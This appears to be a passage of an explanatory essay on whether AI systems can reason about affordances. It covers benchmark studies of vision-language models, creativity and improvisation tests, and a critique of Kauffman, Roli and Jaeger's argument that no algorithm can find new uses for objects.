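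For *TEXT2AFFORD*, Adak, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) created new test material by labelling objects in everyday sentences with 15 classes of affordance. The language models of the time reasoned poorly about uncommon uses, and models also trained on images were not necessarily better. Both kinds improved after training on a few examples. These scores, like GPT-3's, are now out of date, but the improvement suggests that part of the early failure came from a lack of relevant training.

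### Places to sit

Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*, tested 18 vision-language models, the newest from 2025, on 40 unpublished photographs and compared the models' answers with those of 2,043 people. Three of the 15 tasks concerned affordances: listing what someone could do in the scene, telling a blind person how to walk through it, and describing where one might sit.

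Most of the tasks have no single right answer, so the researchers measured how close a model's answer was to the answers people gave. They first turned each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, which lets a program calculate the distance between two answers. Their score is

(d − L) / (U − L)

where d is the typical distance between the model's answers and people's, L is how far people's answers to the same photograph lie from one another, and U is roughly how far they lie from answers about a different photograph. If L is 0.2, U is 0.7 and d is 0.3, the score is 0.2. A score of 0 means the model is as close to people as they are to each other, and a score of 1 means it might as well be describing another picture.

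On affordance tasks, the models scored about 0.18 worse than on the other tasks. Better prompts helped with questions about sounds, smells and feelings, but not with affordances. Rosenberg and colleagues then checked six possible explanations:

- The affordance prompts were not unusually long.
- The models did not hedge more about affordances than about other things.
- Their answers about affordances were no more generic than their answers about basic facts.
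- Replacing the photographs with detailed written descriptions of the layout did not help. The models' average score went from 0.16 to 0.22, while people who read the same descriptions scored 0.11.
- Telling the models that they were standing where the camera was helped slightly, mainly with sitting.
- Image captions seldom tell a viewer what he or she could do in the scene.

The last of these explanations is the most promising. People rarely write down what every reader can see, so a model's training captions will include few sentences like "you could sit here" for a photograph of a sofa. But showing that this scarcity causes the gap would take an experiment that added such sentences to the training data.

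Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that learning from images and text "is insufficient for affordance-based scene understanding". This goes further than the evidence, because the score measures how closely an answer resembles people's answers, not whether it is correct. The instructions for the sitting task asked for "any and all surfaces" where one might reasonably sit. If most people mention only the sofa and a model also lists a low wall and the bottom stair, the model has followed the instructions better but may score worse. The models' answers were on average about four times as long as people's. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that the difference was no greater for affordances than for other tasks. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since extra detail may matter more in a list of seats than in the name of a place. The models also gave some very poor answers, with 6.2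 per cent scoring above 1 on affordance tasks, compared with 1.2 per cent for basic facts.

Models may be slowly improving at affordances, despite the finding that newer ones were no better. The estimated trend was towards improvement, and its margin of error only just included no change. The data don't cover models released in 2026. Tests with a right answer, such as asking which objects exceed a robot's stated weight limit, give firmer evidence of error.

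Even a real difference between a model's answers may have little to do with affordances. In *Context-Dependent Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models*, Farzulla (2026) calls a model's statements about possible uses "affordance reports" to distinguish them from what is physically feasible. In one example, a model described a dining table as a surface for meals, but as a barrier when told to answer as a security professional. The table affords both uses, so the role changed only which one the model mentioned.

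In an earlier version of the study, Farzulla had treated low overlap between such reports as a sign of how far affordances depend on context. When he rechecked the data, he found that 363 of one model's 3,213 readable answers were empty lists, most of them from prompts that asked it to answer as a chef. His program had counted every comparison with an empty list as zero overlap. He then ran a new experiment on 48 images, varying the role, the wording of the question and the random element in the models' answers. Changing the role altered one model's answers slightly more than rewording the question did, though the difference could have been due to chance. Rewording had the larger effect on the other model. A researcher who compares a model's reports under two prompts therefore needs to know how much the reports would vary without the change being studied.

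### Bricks and improvised tools

The psychologist J. P. Guilford devised the Alternative Uses Task in the 1960s. People get the name of an ordinary object, such as a brick, and a few minutes to think of unusual uses for it, whereas Glenberg and Robertson's participants judged uses that someone else had thought of. Researchers typically score the number, variety and originality of the ideas.

In 2023 Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini asked 256 people and some chatbots, including one based on GPT-4, to come up with uses for a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots, which are now several generations old, gave more creative ideas on average, though the best human ideas matched or beat theirs. This shows that a system can produce original uses without having held a rope, but an originality score doesn't measure whether the uses would work. For example, moulding a key from melted candle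 wax might score well, although the key would snap in most locks.

MacGyver, a set of more than 1,600 problems by Yufei Tian and colleagues, makes feasibility part of the test. Each problem gives a goal and a list of available objects, and a solution usually requires using one of them in an unfamiliar way. To recover a ring from under a heavy cupboard, for instance, someone might tape two rulers together and sweep it out. Some problems have no solution, so a good answer may be that the goal can't be achieved. When Tian and colleagues tested models up to GPT-4, the models often proposed physically impossible steps. People did well on familiar kinds of problem but struggled with those that needed specialist knowledge. Asking a model to check and revise its own steps improved its solutions.

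*Conceptual blending in humans and language models* (2026) offers an account of how people find such solutions. Someone who needs to change a light bulb first works out what would help, such as height and support. She then notices that a chair has features that provide these, and sees it as a stepstool. The paper links this flexibility to human bodies and the goals that come with them. A language model can also get from "height and support" to "chair" in words, but it may lack a way to check that a particular chair is high enough for a particular person, which takes the kind of measurement Warren made with stairs.

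Judges of the MacGyver solutions read them without trying them, so a plan could pass because it sounded workable. A stricter test is to carry out the plan. *Knowing Is Not Seeing. Limits of Physical Problem Solving in VLMs* (2026) moves toward this by putting vision-language models into physical puzzle games that researchers had designed for people. In a game, a badly placed object falls however well the model explained its choice. But simulated objects obey the programmer's physics, so success there does not guarantee that the same plan would work with real objects. Knowing how to do a task also does not ensure that a real machine can do it. Google DeepMind's humanoid usually failed to screw in a light bulb, though any recent language model could have explained how.

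## The argument that possible uses cannot be listed and so cannot be computed

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and the computer scientist Andrea Roli argue that when an object has uses nobody has thought of yet, no algorithm can find them. They based the argument on set theory in *The world is not a theorem* (Kauffman and Roli, 2021). In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022), they and the biologist Johannes Jaeger extended it to artificial intelligence and concluded that no algorithm can have general intelligence. They define an affordance as "the use of X to accomplish Y", which covers any job an object might do.

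### The engine block

Their favourite example is the engine block of a car. It can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold wine bottles in its cylinders, weigh down papers, or crack a coconut on one of its corners. From such cases Roli and colleagues reason roughly as follows:

1. An object's uses are indefinite. Nobody can say in advance what they all are, or how many there are.
2. The uses have no natural order, and we cannot deduce one from another. Knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight does not tell us that it can open coconuts.
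3. An algorithm works within its program's ontology, so it can only produce new combinations of what is already there.
4. An algorithm therefore cannot find a use that is neither in its ontology nor deducible from it.
5. Organisms do find such uses. New Caledonian crows solve problems with tools, and a person can stop a leaking ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and some duct tape.
6. So organisms can do things that no algorithm can.

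They compare a program to a box of Lego. The bricks fit together in a huge number of ways, but only those their shape allows. A child who also has sticky tape and a knife can make things that nobody could have specified beforehand. They think learning programs have the same limit as the bricks. A program that concludes from many examples that all ravens are black must already have the categories "raven" and "black".

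Roli and colleagues also argue that a system can have goals only if it maintains itself through parts that keep producing one another, which theorists call organisational closure. A living cell, for example, makes proteins and fats, some of which form its membrane, and the membrane keeps conditions inside the cell suitable for making more of them. Roli and colleagues conclude that because an algorithm has no goals, it has no affordances of its own and no means of picking out new ones.

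Kauffman and Roli did not rely on that premise in 2021. In a footnote to the first version of their paper, they even allow the agent to be "an artificial system or even an inanimate object". They also imagine robots mining a distant planet. One robot dents its side on a rock, and the dent happens to fit the obsidian knobs that stick out of other rocks, so the robot gets better at finding obsidian. Having found this new affordance by accident, the robots add a variable for dents to their control programs. Kauffman and Roli deny only that a program could have predicted this, which is a much weaker claim than the one they made with Jaeger a year later.

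They also concede that affordances can be modelled, though "only in the syntactic frame already defined for the model". Roli and colleagues accept that a planning program could work out how to open the coconut if it knew that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting breakable things on such corners breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable. The argument therefore does not count against a program that decides whether a given person can climb a given stair, or against using rough sets to sort basketball players by whether they can dunk.

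### Sets with unknown members

The set-theory version starts from the axiom of extensionality, under which two sets with the same members are the same set. Let A be the uses of a screwdriver and B the uses of an engine block. Scraping putty off a window belongs to A. Kauffman and Roli say we can't show that A and B differ by showing that this use doesn't belong to B, because somebody may yet find a way to do it with an engine block. They conclude that the axiom, and therefore set theory, fails for affordances. The published version, *The World Is Not a Theorem* (2021), also denies that there are numbers or equations in this domain. It limits the claim to how uses emerge over time, and accepts that we can model the organisms that exist at a given moment.

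The argument involves confusing what makes two sets identical with how we find out whether they are. Mathematicians prove theorems about the set of programs that eventually stop, even though no algorithm can decide for every program whether it belongs. We can also use sets for things that change over time, for example by defining one set of the uses people had found for screwdrivers by 1900 and another of those found by 2000.

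Kauffman and Roli reply that future uses don't have names yet, whereas we can write any real number as a sequence of symbols from a known alphabet. But descriptions of uses are sequences of symbols too. "Crack a coconut on a corner of an engine block" has 46 characters, counting spaces. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27⁴⁶, or about 10⁶⁶, sequences of that length. A simple program could in principle print every sequence in order of length, so it would eventually print a description of every use that anyone could put into words.

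The program would also print a great deal of nonsense. Kauffman and Roli mention Jorge Luis Borges's story about a library that contains every possible book, and they point out that a book means something only to a reader. Their reply is fair, because the program needs some way to tell which sequences describe a use that would work. The difficulty is therefore more in checking uses than in listing them.

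### Checking one use at a time

We often manage without a complete list. The prime numbers never end, but a program can test whether any given number is prime. Similarly, if the goal is to open a coconut, a robot can try something and then check whether the coconut is open.

Kauffman and Roli could answer that "prime" has a fixed definition, whereas new uses often come with new goals. Their example is using a screwdriver to short an electrical connection. Nobody could have done this in 1265, and presumably nobody had that goal. The argument is strongest for cases like this, where the goal is new. It gives much less reason to doubt that an algorithm could find a new way to reach an old goal.

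Calling such uses uncomputable also raises a technical problem. For any finite set of yes-or-no questions with definite answers, some algorithm answers them all correctly, because a program can contain a table of the answers. With 1,000 objects and 1,000 actions there are a million questions, and one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible tables is right. We may not know which one, but that is a problem of learning, not computability. A proof of uncomputability requires infinitely many questions, and usually shows that any program able to answer them could also solve a problem already known to be unsolvable. Roli and colleagues offer no such proof, and they call the uses indefinite while leaving open whether they are infinite.

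Roli and colleagues weaken their own first premise when they answer the objection that chess programs might be able to come up with something new, since their moves often surprise us. They reply that the surprise only reflects our limited knowledge and computing power, because the moves still follow from the program. This is right, but if people can fail to foresee what a program will deduce, their failure to foresee a use does not show that no program could deduce it.

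### Unknown answers and missing ones

The table of answers exists only if the questions have answers, and Kauffman and Roli (2023), in *What is consciousness?*, deny that questions about the future always do. One of their examples is the swim bladder, which they say evolved from the lungs of lungfish and helps a fish control its buoyancy. They argue that half a million years before it emerged, there was "no fact of the matter" about whether it would, because mutations often depend on quantum chance. They say there was also no fact of the matter 5,000 years ago about whether the crossbow would emerge.

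Physics determined whether a sac of air would help a fish of a certain shape and weight to float, though the question of whether any fish would ever come to use a lung this way may have had no answer in advance. Gibson's affordances are like the fact about floating, since they exist whether or not anyone uses them. Kauffman and Roli seem to accept this for engine blocks, because they say it is really true that the corners could crack coconuts.

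Some affordances depend on other things existing first. A screwdriver could not be used to connect two electrical wires before there was wiring, so a program in 1265 could not have tested that use. Once wires exist, a program can determine that a steel blade will conduct between them.

Kauffman and Roli add that we can't even assign probabilities to future uses, because we don't know the full range of outcomes. This is a serious problem for long-term technology forecasting, but not for a robot with an immediate task, such as opening a coconut.

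They also argue in their 2023 paper that no classical system, meaning one without quantum effects, can model possibilities. They say that something can be possibly true and possibly false at once, whereas a classical system can't be in two contradictory states. But a model doesn't have to share the properties of what it models. A weather program can store a 30 per cent chance of rain and a 70 per cent chance of no rain while the computer remains in one definite state.

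### Forces, pixels and rent

Whether a program can deduce a new use for an object depends on the program's variables. If they are only the names of uses, such as "paperweight" and "chassis", it cannot deduce that an engine block can crack a coconut. But suppose a physical simulation records the shape, mass, stiffness and breaking strength of each object. A 1.5 kg coconut that falls one metre gains 1.5 × 9.8 × 1, or about 15 joules of energy. If its shell breaks at 10 joules when it hits a sharp iron corner of the block, the simulated coconut will crack, even though nobody listed "nutcracker" as a use of engine blocks. The second premise is therefore true of the names of uses, but we can often deduce a use from the properties that make it possible.

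Pixels are even less specific than forces. A camera can record things invented after it was designed, and a network can learn to group the images into categories that nobody labelled. For example, the robot arm of Kilic and colleagues learned its own categories of objects from depth images.

Roli and colleagues anticipated this objection from deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks. They argue that such a network still has an implicit ontology, which comes from the algorithm and the training. It can find correlations only between variables that someone has defined, and designers choose the function that measures its success. Without this guidance, every accidental pattern in the data would count as meaningful.

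These points are correct, and designers of learning robots do make such choices. But an implicit ontology that includes every pattern the pixels can express is hardly a limit. The reply also makes the claim difficult to test, because one could give the same reply about any use that a program found. If a robot inferred that it could crack the coconut on the block, Roli and colleagues would say that its programmers had already supplied the opportunity, so it had not discovered anything new.

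The choice of variables still sets limits. Roli and colleagues mention frying eggs on a hot engine, a use that a simulation without heat could never show. Kauffman and Roli's uses for a screwdriver include tying it to a stick to spear fish, then renting out the spear for 5 per cent of the catch. A simulation of forces could show that the spear works, but it cannot represent rent, which depends on an agreement between people. As with Gibson's postbox, measuring the object will not reveal that use. A program that processes text can represent it, but only because people have written about renting things.

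### The robot with a coconut

A robot can also test things that its programmers never described. To show that this doesn't help, Roli and colleagues imagine a robot that has to open a coconut and whose only tool is an engine block it uses as a paperweight. Throwing the coconut at a wall doesn't work. In one solution, which Kauffman and Roli described in 2023, the robot turns the block by 40 degrees, tips it to 24 degrees, picks up the coconut and drives it against a corner, stopping before it destroys the coconut.

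The robot might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp and has moved to the left. The robot has no way to determine which of these facts will be useful, and turning the block brings no visible progress towards opening the coconut. The robot therefore can't improve step by step, as a robot learning to walk can, and has to rely on luck.

Suppose the solution takes four steps, with ten options for each. If the robot could recognise each correct step, random guessing would take 40 guesses on average. If it learns only whether the coconut opened, it needs an average of 10,000 attempts at the full sequence, so the lack of feedback is a serious handicap. But Kauffman and Roli say that there are indefinitely many other ways to crack a coconut on an engine block. If 100 of the 10,000 sequences work, the average falls to 100 attempts. The robot could also try its ideas in a simulation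 first, or start with suggestions from a pretrained model.

The conclusion became weaker between the two papers. In 2022 the answer to whether the robot could connect the steps was "it cannot". In 2023 Kauffman and Roli wrote that a robot "can rarely" find such a combination, and only on a very long timescale. If a robot can do so rarely, then an algorithm can do it, and the remaining question is how fast, which is for experiments to settle.

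Their account of evolution, in which lungs became swim bladders through random variation and natural selection, also suggests that blind search can find new uses. Roli and colleagues reply that simulated evolution always gets stuck. In Avida, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete, the programs can evolve into parasites or predators, but they can feed only on what the designers made a potential food source. This may well be true of closed simulations, but a robot in a kitchen acts in the physical world, where a coconut will break on anything hard enough, whether or not a programmer thought of it.

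Gershenson (2011), in *Are Minds Computable?*, had made a related point in reply to an earlier argument by Kauffman. He agreed that Turing machines may be insufficient to model minds, but thought the crucial difference was interaction. A standard Turing machine has its whole input on the tape when it starts, whereas the output of an "open" one depends on what arrives while it is running, so nobody can work out that output beforehand. This explains how a program can acquire information its programmers didn't have, but its rules for handling each new input can still be an algorithm.

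### Whether a search for uses needs a goal of one's own

The premise about goals doesn't fill the gap in the argument. Designers set the goals of most learning systems in advance, but this affects what a system looks for, not whether the system can find it. For example, a robot can look for a way to open a coconut because its owner is hungry.

Roli and colleagues add that an AI system's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, whereas an organism's actions come partly from its own organisation and history. But a program with a memory also has a history. Two copies of a chess program that have learned from different games may choose different moves in the same position. The program's memories came from earlier inputs, as did most of an animal's memories.

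Computers can also implement organisational closure. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) acknowledges that researchers have simulated self-producing systems, including programs that rewrite their own rules. He objects that these programs don't make their own hardware, while a cell makes the machinery that reads its genes. This is an important difference between a simulated cell and a living one, but Jaeger would have to explain why a robot must make its own hardware before it can discover uses for an engine block.

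Enactivists have also disagreed about whether Turing's machine lacks closure. *Conscious enactive computation* (2018) describes how Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke distinguish the behavioural autonomy of a dishwasher on a timer from the constitutive autonomy of a living thing. It also describes an alternative from Mario Villalobos, who drew on Wells's reading of Turing and treated the machine as a feedback loop, since what it writes on its tape can affect what it later reads, and so what it does next. On this view, the machine is less like a one-way chain from input to output, although it still doesn't produce its own parts.

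The premise is more convincing as a claim about whose affordance it is, since an open coconut benefits the owner and not the robot.

### Whether brains escape

If the argument works against computers, it may work against brains too. A brain receives signals from a limited set of sense organs, and its cells obey physical laws. If a computer could simulate those cells closely enough, then whatever process lets a person see a new use for a cork would also run on the computer. Kauffman and Roli therefore need to explain why brains are different.

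In 2023 Kauffman and Roli answered that the mind is partly quantum. As evidence, they cited data on telepathy and precognition, and reports that random number generators behave less randomly around major public events such as the death of Nelson Mandela. They also cited studies in which people supposedly altered the outcome of a physics experiment by trying to. Most scientists don't accept that such effects exist, so this is weak evidence for the claim.

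Even if brains did use quantum effects, that would not put what they do beyond computation, because an ordinary Turing machine can compute anything that a quantum computer can, though it may take far longer. A Turing machine cannot produce genuinely random events, but a robot could carry a device that does. Gershenson argued in 2011 that a better explanation of minds doesn't require quantum mechanics. In more recent work, Jaeger looks for the difference between living things and machines in how living things are organised. This avoids the problem with quantum effects but brings back the question of why that organisation could not be simulated.

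### Insight and machine proofs

Roli and colleagues give mathematics as an example of thinking that no algorithm can do. They quote Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, describing the work as stumbling around a series of dark rooms until he found each light switch. In their view, each switch was an insight that Wiles reached by neither deduction nor induction. They also give a puzzle in which the answer is the number of closed loops in the digits. For example, 8096 would give 5, because the 8 has two loops and the other digits have one each. To solve the puzzle, one has to stop doing algebra and look at the shapes of the digits.

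We can now compare this claim with proofs that AI has found. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026) that OpenAI posted the manuscripts, by an unreleased model, on 6 October and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. The 722 manuscripts contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45 per cent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

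The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026) that a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. The system used a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on its third day of running. The theorem implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of the data than a classical computer needs. Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the proof has a certificate from the proof checker Lean and that human experts have read and understood it.

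These systems run on digital computers, so they are algorithms in the sense that Roli and colleagues use. Finding a difficult proof therefore doesn't require a non-algorithmic insight, however it feels to the mathematician. The best reply draws on Roli and colleagues' own claim that all proofs have a deductive structure, so an algorithm might find one by searching through combinations of what the axioms already imply. Jaeger had already listed intricate proofs with many steps among the tasks at which algorithms beat people. But Fermat's Last Theorem also follows from axioms, so anyone who gives this reply can no longer use Wiles's dark rooms as evidence against algorithms.

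The proofs don't address other parts of the argument. People had posed these problems, so the results don't show that a model can decide which questions are worth asking. People can check a proof line by line, but to check a new use for an engine block they usually have to try it, and the block may have properties that nobody has described. The proofs also don't show whether the model wanted anything.

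### Relevance and the frame problem

Jaeger's later work puts more weight on how an organism decides what matters. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) use the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between a "small world", where every problem is well defined, and a "large world", where clues are scarce and ambiguous and an agent has to work out what the problem is before solving it. They argue that algorithms exist only in small worlds, because someone has to supply an algorithm's variables and goals. Organisms live in a large world and have to pick out what is relevant to them.

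This is a broad version of the frame problem. Steedman's planning logic dealt with the narrow version, which concerns what an action leaves unchanged. The broad version is the problem of how an agent knows which of countless facts are relevant to what it is doing. A robot about to lift a coconut should take its weight into account and ignore the colour of the ceiling. If the robot had to check every fact for relevance first, it would never lift the coconut.

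Jaeger and colleagues argue that no algorithm can solve this problem, because any attempt leads to an infinite regress. To search for the relevant facts, a program must determine where to search. That depends on what is relevant, which requires another search, and so on. Rules of thumb don't help, they say, because the program must first determine that a rule suits the situation.

The regress shows that an agent can't choose every frame by searching for it, but the process could start with a mechanism that responds without searching. The bacterium in their own example works this way. Mechanisms that evolved by trial and error make it swim towards nutrients and away from toxins, and a few lines of code could follow the same rule.

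Jaeger and colleagues would answer that the code's frame comes from a programmer, whereas the bacterium's comes from its own history and serves its survival. An organism's goals, actions and affordances also keep changing one another. For example, an animal that learns to open coconuts may start to look for hard corners, and a rock it used to ignore becomes useful. These are good reasons to think a fixed list of relevant features will eventually fail, but they don't show that a program could not revise its list as it learned.

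Language models can handle many everyday cases. SayCan's model suggested a sponge for a spilled drink without anyone listing all the irrelevant facts about the kitchen. Jaeger would call this mimicry, because the model learned from text by people who had already worked out what mattered. That explains success on familiar problems better than success on new ones, and models have had mixed results with unusual uses of objects.

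Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can imitate how organisms pick out what is relevant. They claim only that no algorithm can capture it completely, and compare this to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Gödel proved that if a set of axioms is consistent, strong enough for arithmetic, and can be listed by a program, then some statement about numbers can be neither proved nor disproved from it. Roli and colleagues make the same comparison, and add that one can always extend a model to include a behaviour it missed. On this view there is no final model of everything organisms do. But for any particular use somebody finds, there could still be a program that judges it correctly.

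### Being a computer and being computable

The argument over brains often mixes the claim that the brain is a computer with the claim that a computer could model what the brain does. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) separate the two in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, using the example of the Watt governor, a device that regulated steam engines. A typical governor has two weights that swing outwards as the engine speeds up, which closes a valve and slows the engine down. The governor does no calculations, but a computer can model it.

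Jaeger and colleagues object that people who call the brain a computer confuse a model of the brain with the brain itself. Even if this objection to the first claim is entirely correct, a program might still find every use for a stick that a crow finds.

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands don't take the second claim for granted either. They think cognitive scientists have tacitly treated the Church–Turing thesis as a limit on minds. The thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure a person could follow mechanically, but this doesn't imply that everything in nature is such a procedure. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands assume that some physical events, such as radioactive decay, are not computable, and they want researchers to examine whether life and mind also involve anything that is not computable.

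They also warn that nobody has proved that undecidable processes exist in nature. The existing proofs concern mathematical models with something infinite in them, such as unlimited memory or perfect precision, which nature may not contain. Radioactive decay is a different problem, because no algorithm can predict when a given atom will decay. If crows' brains depended on such events, we might be unable to predict what a crow will do next, but we would still need to explain how it finds a use for a stick.
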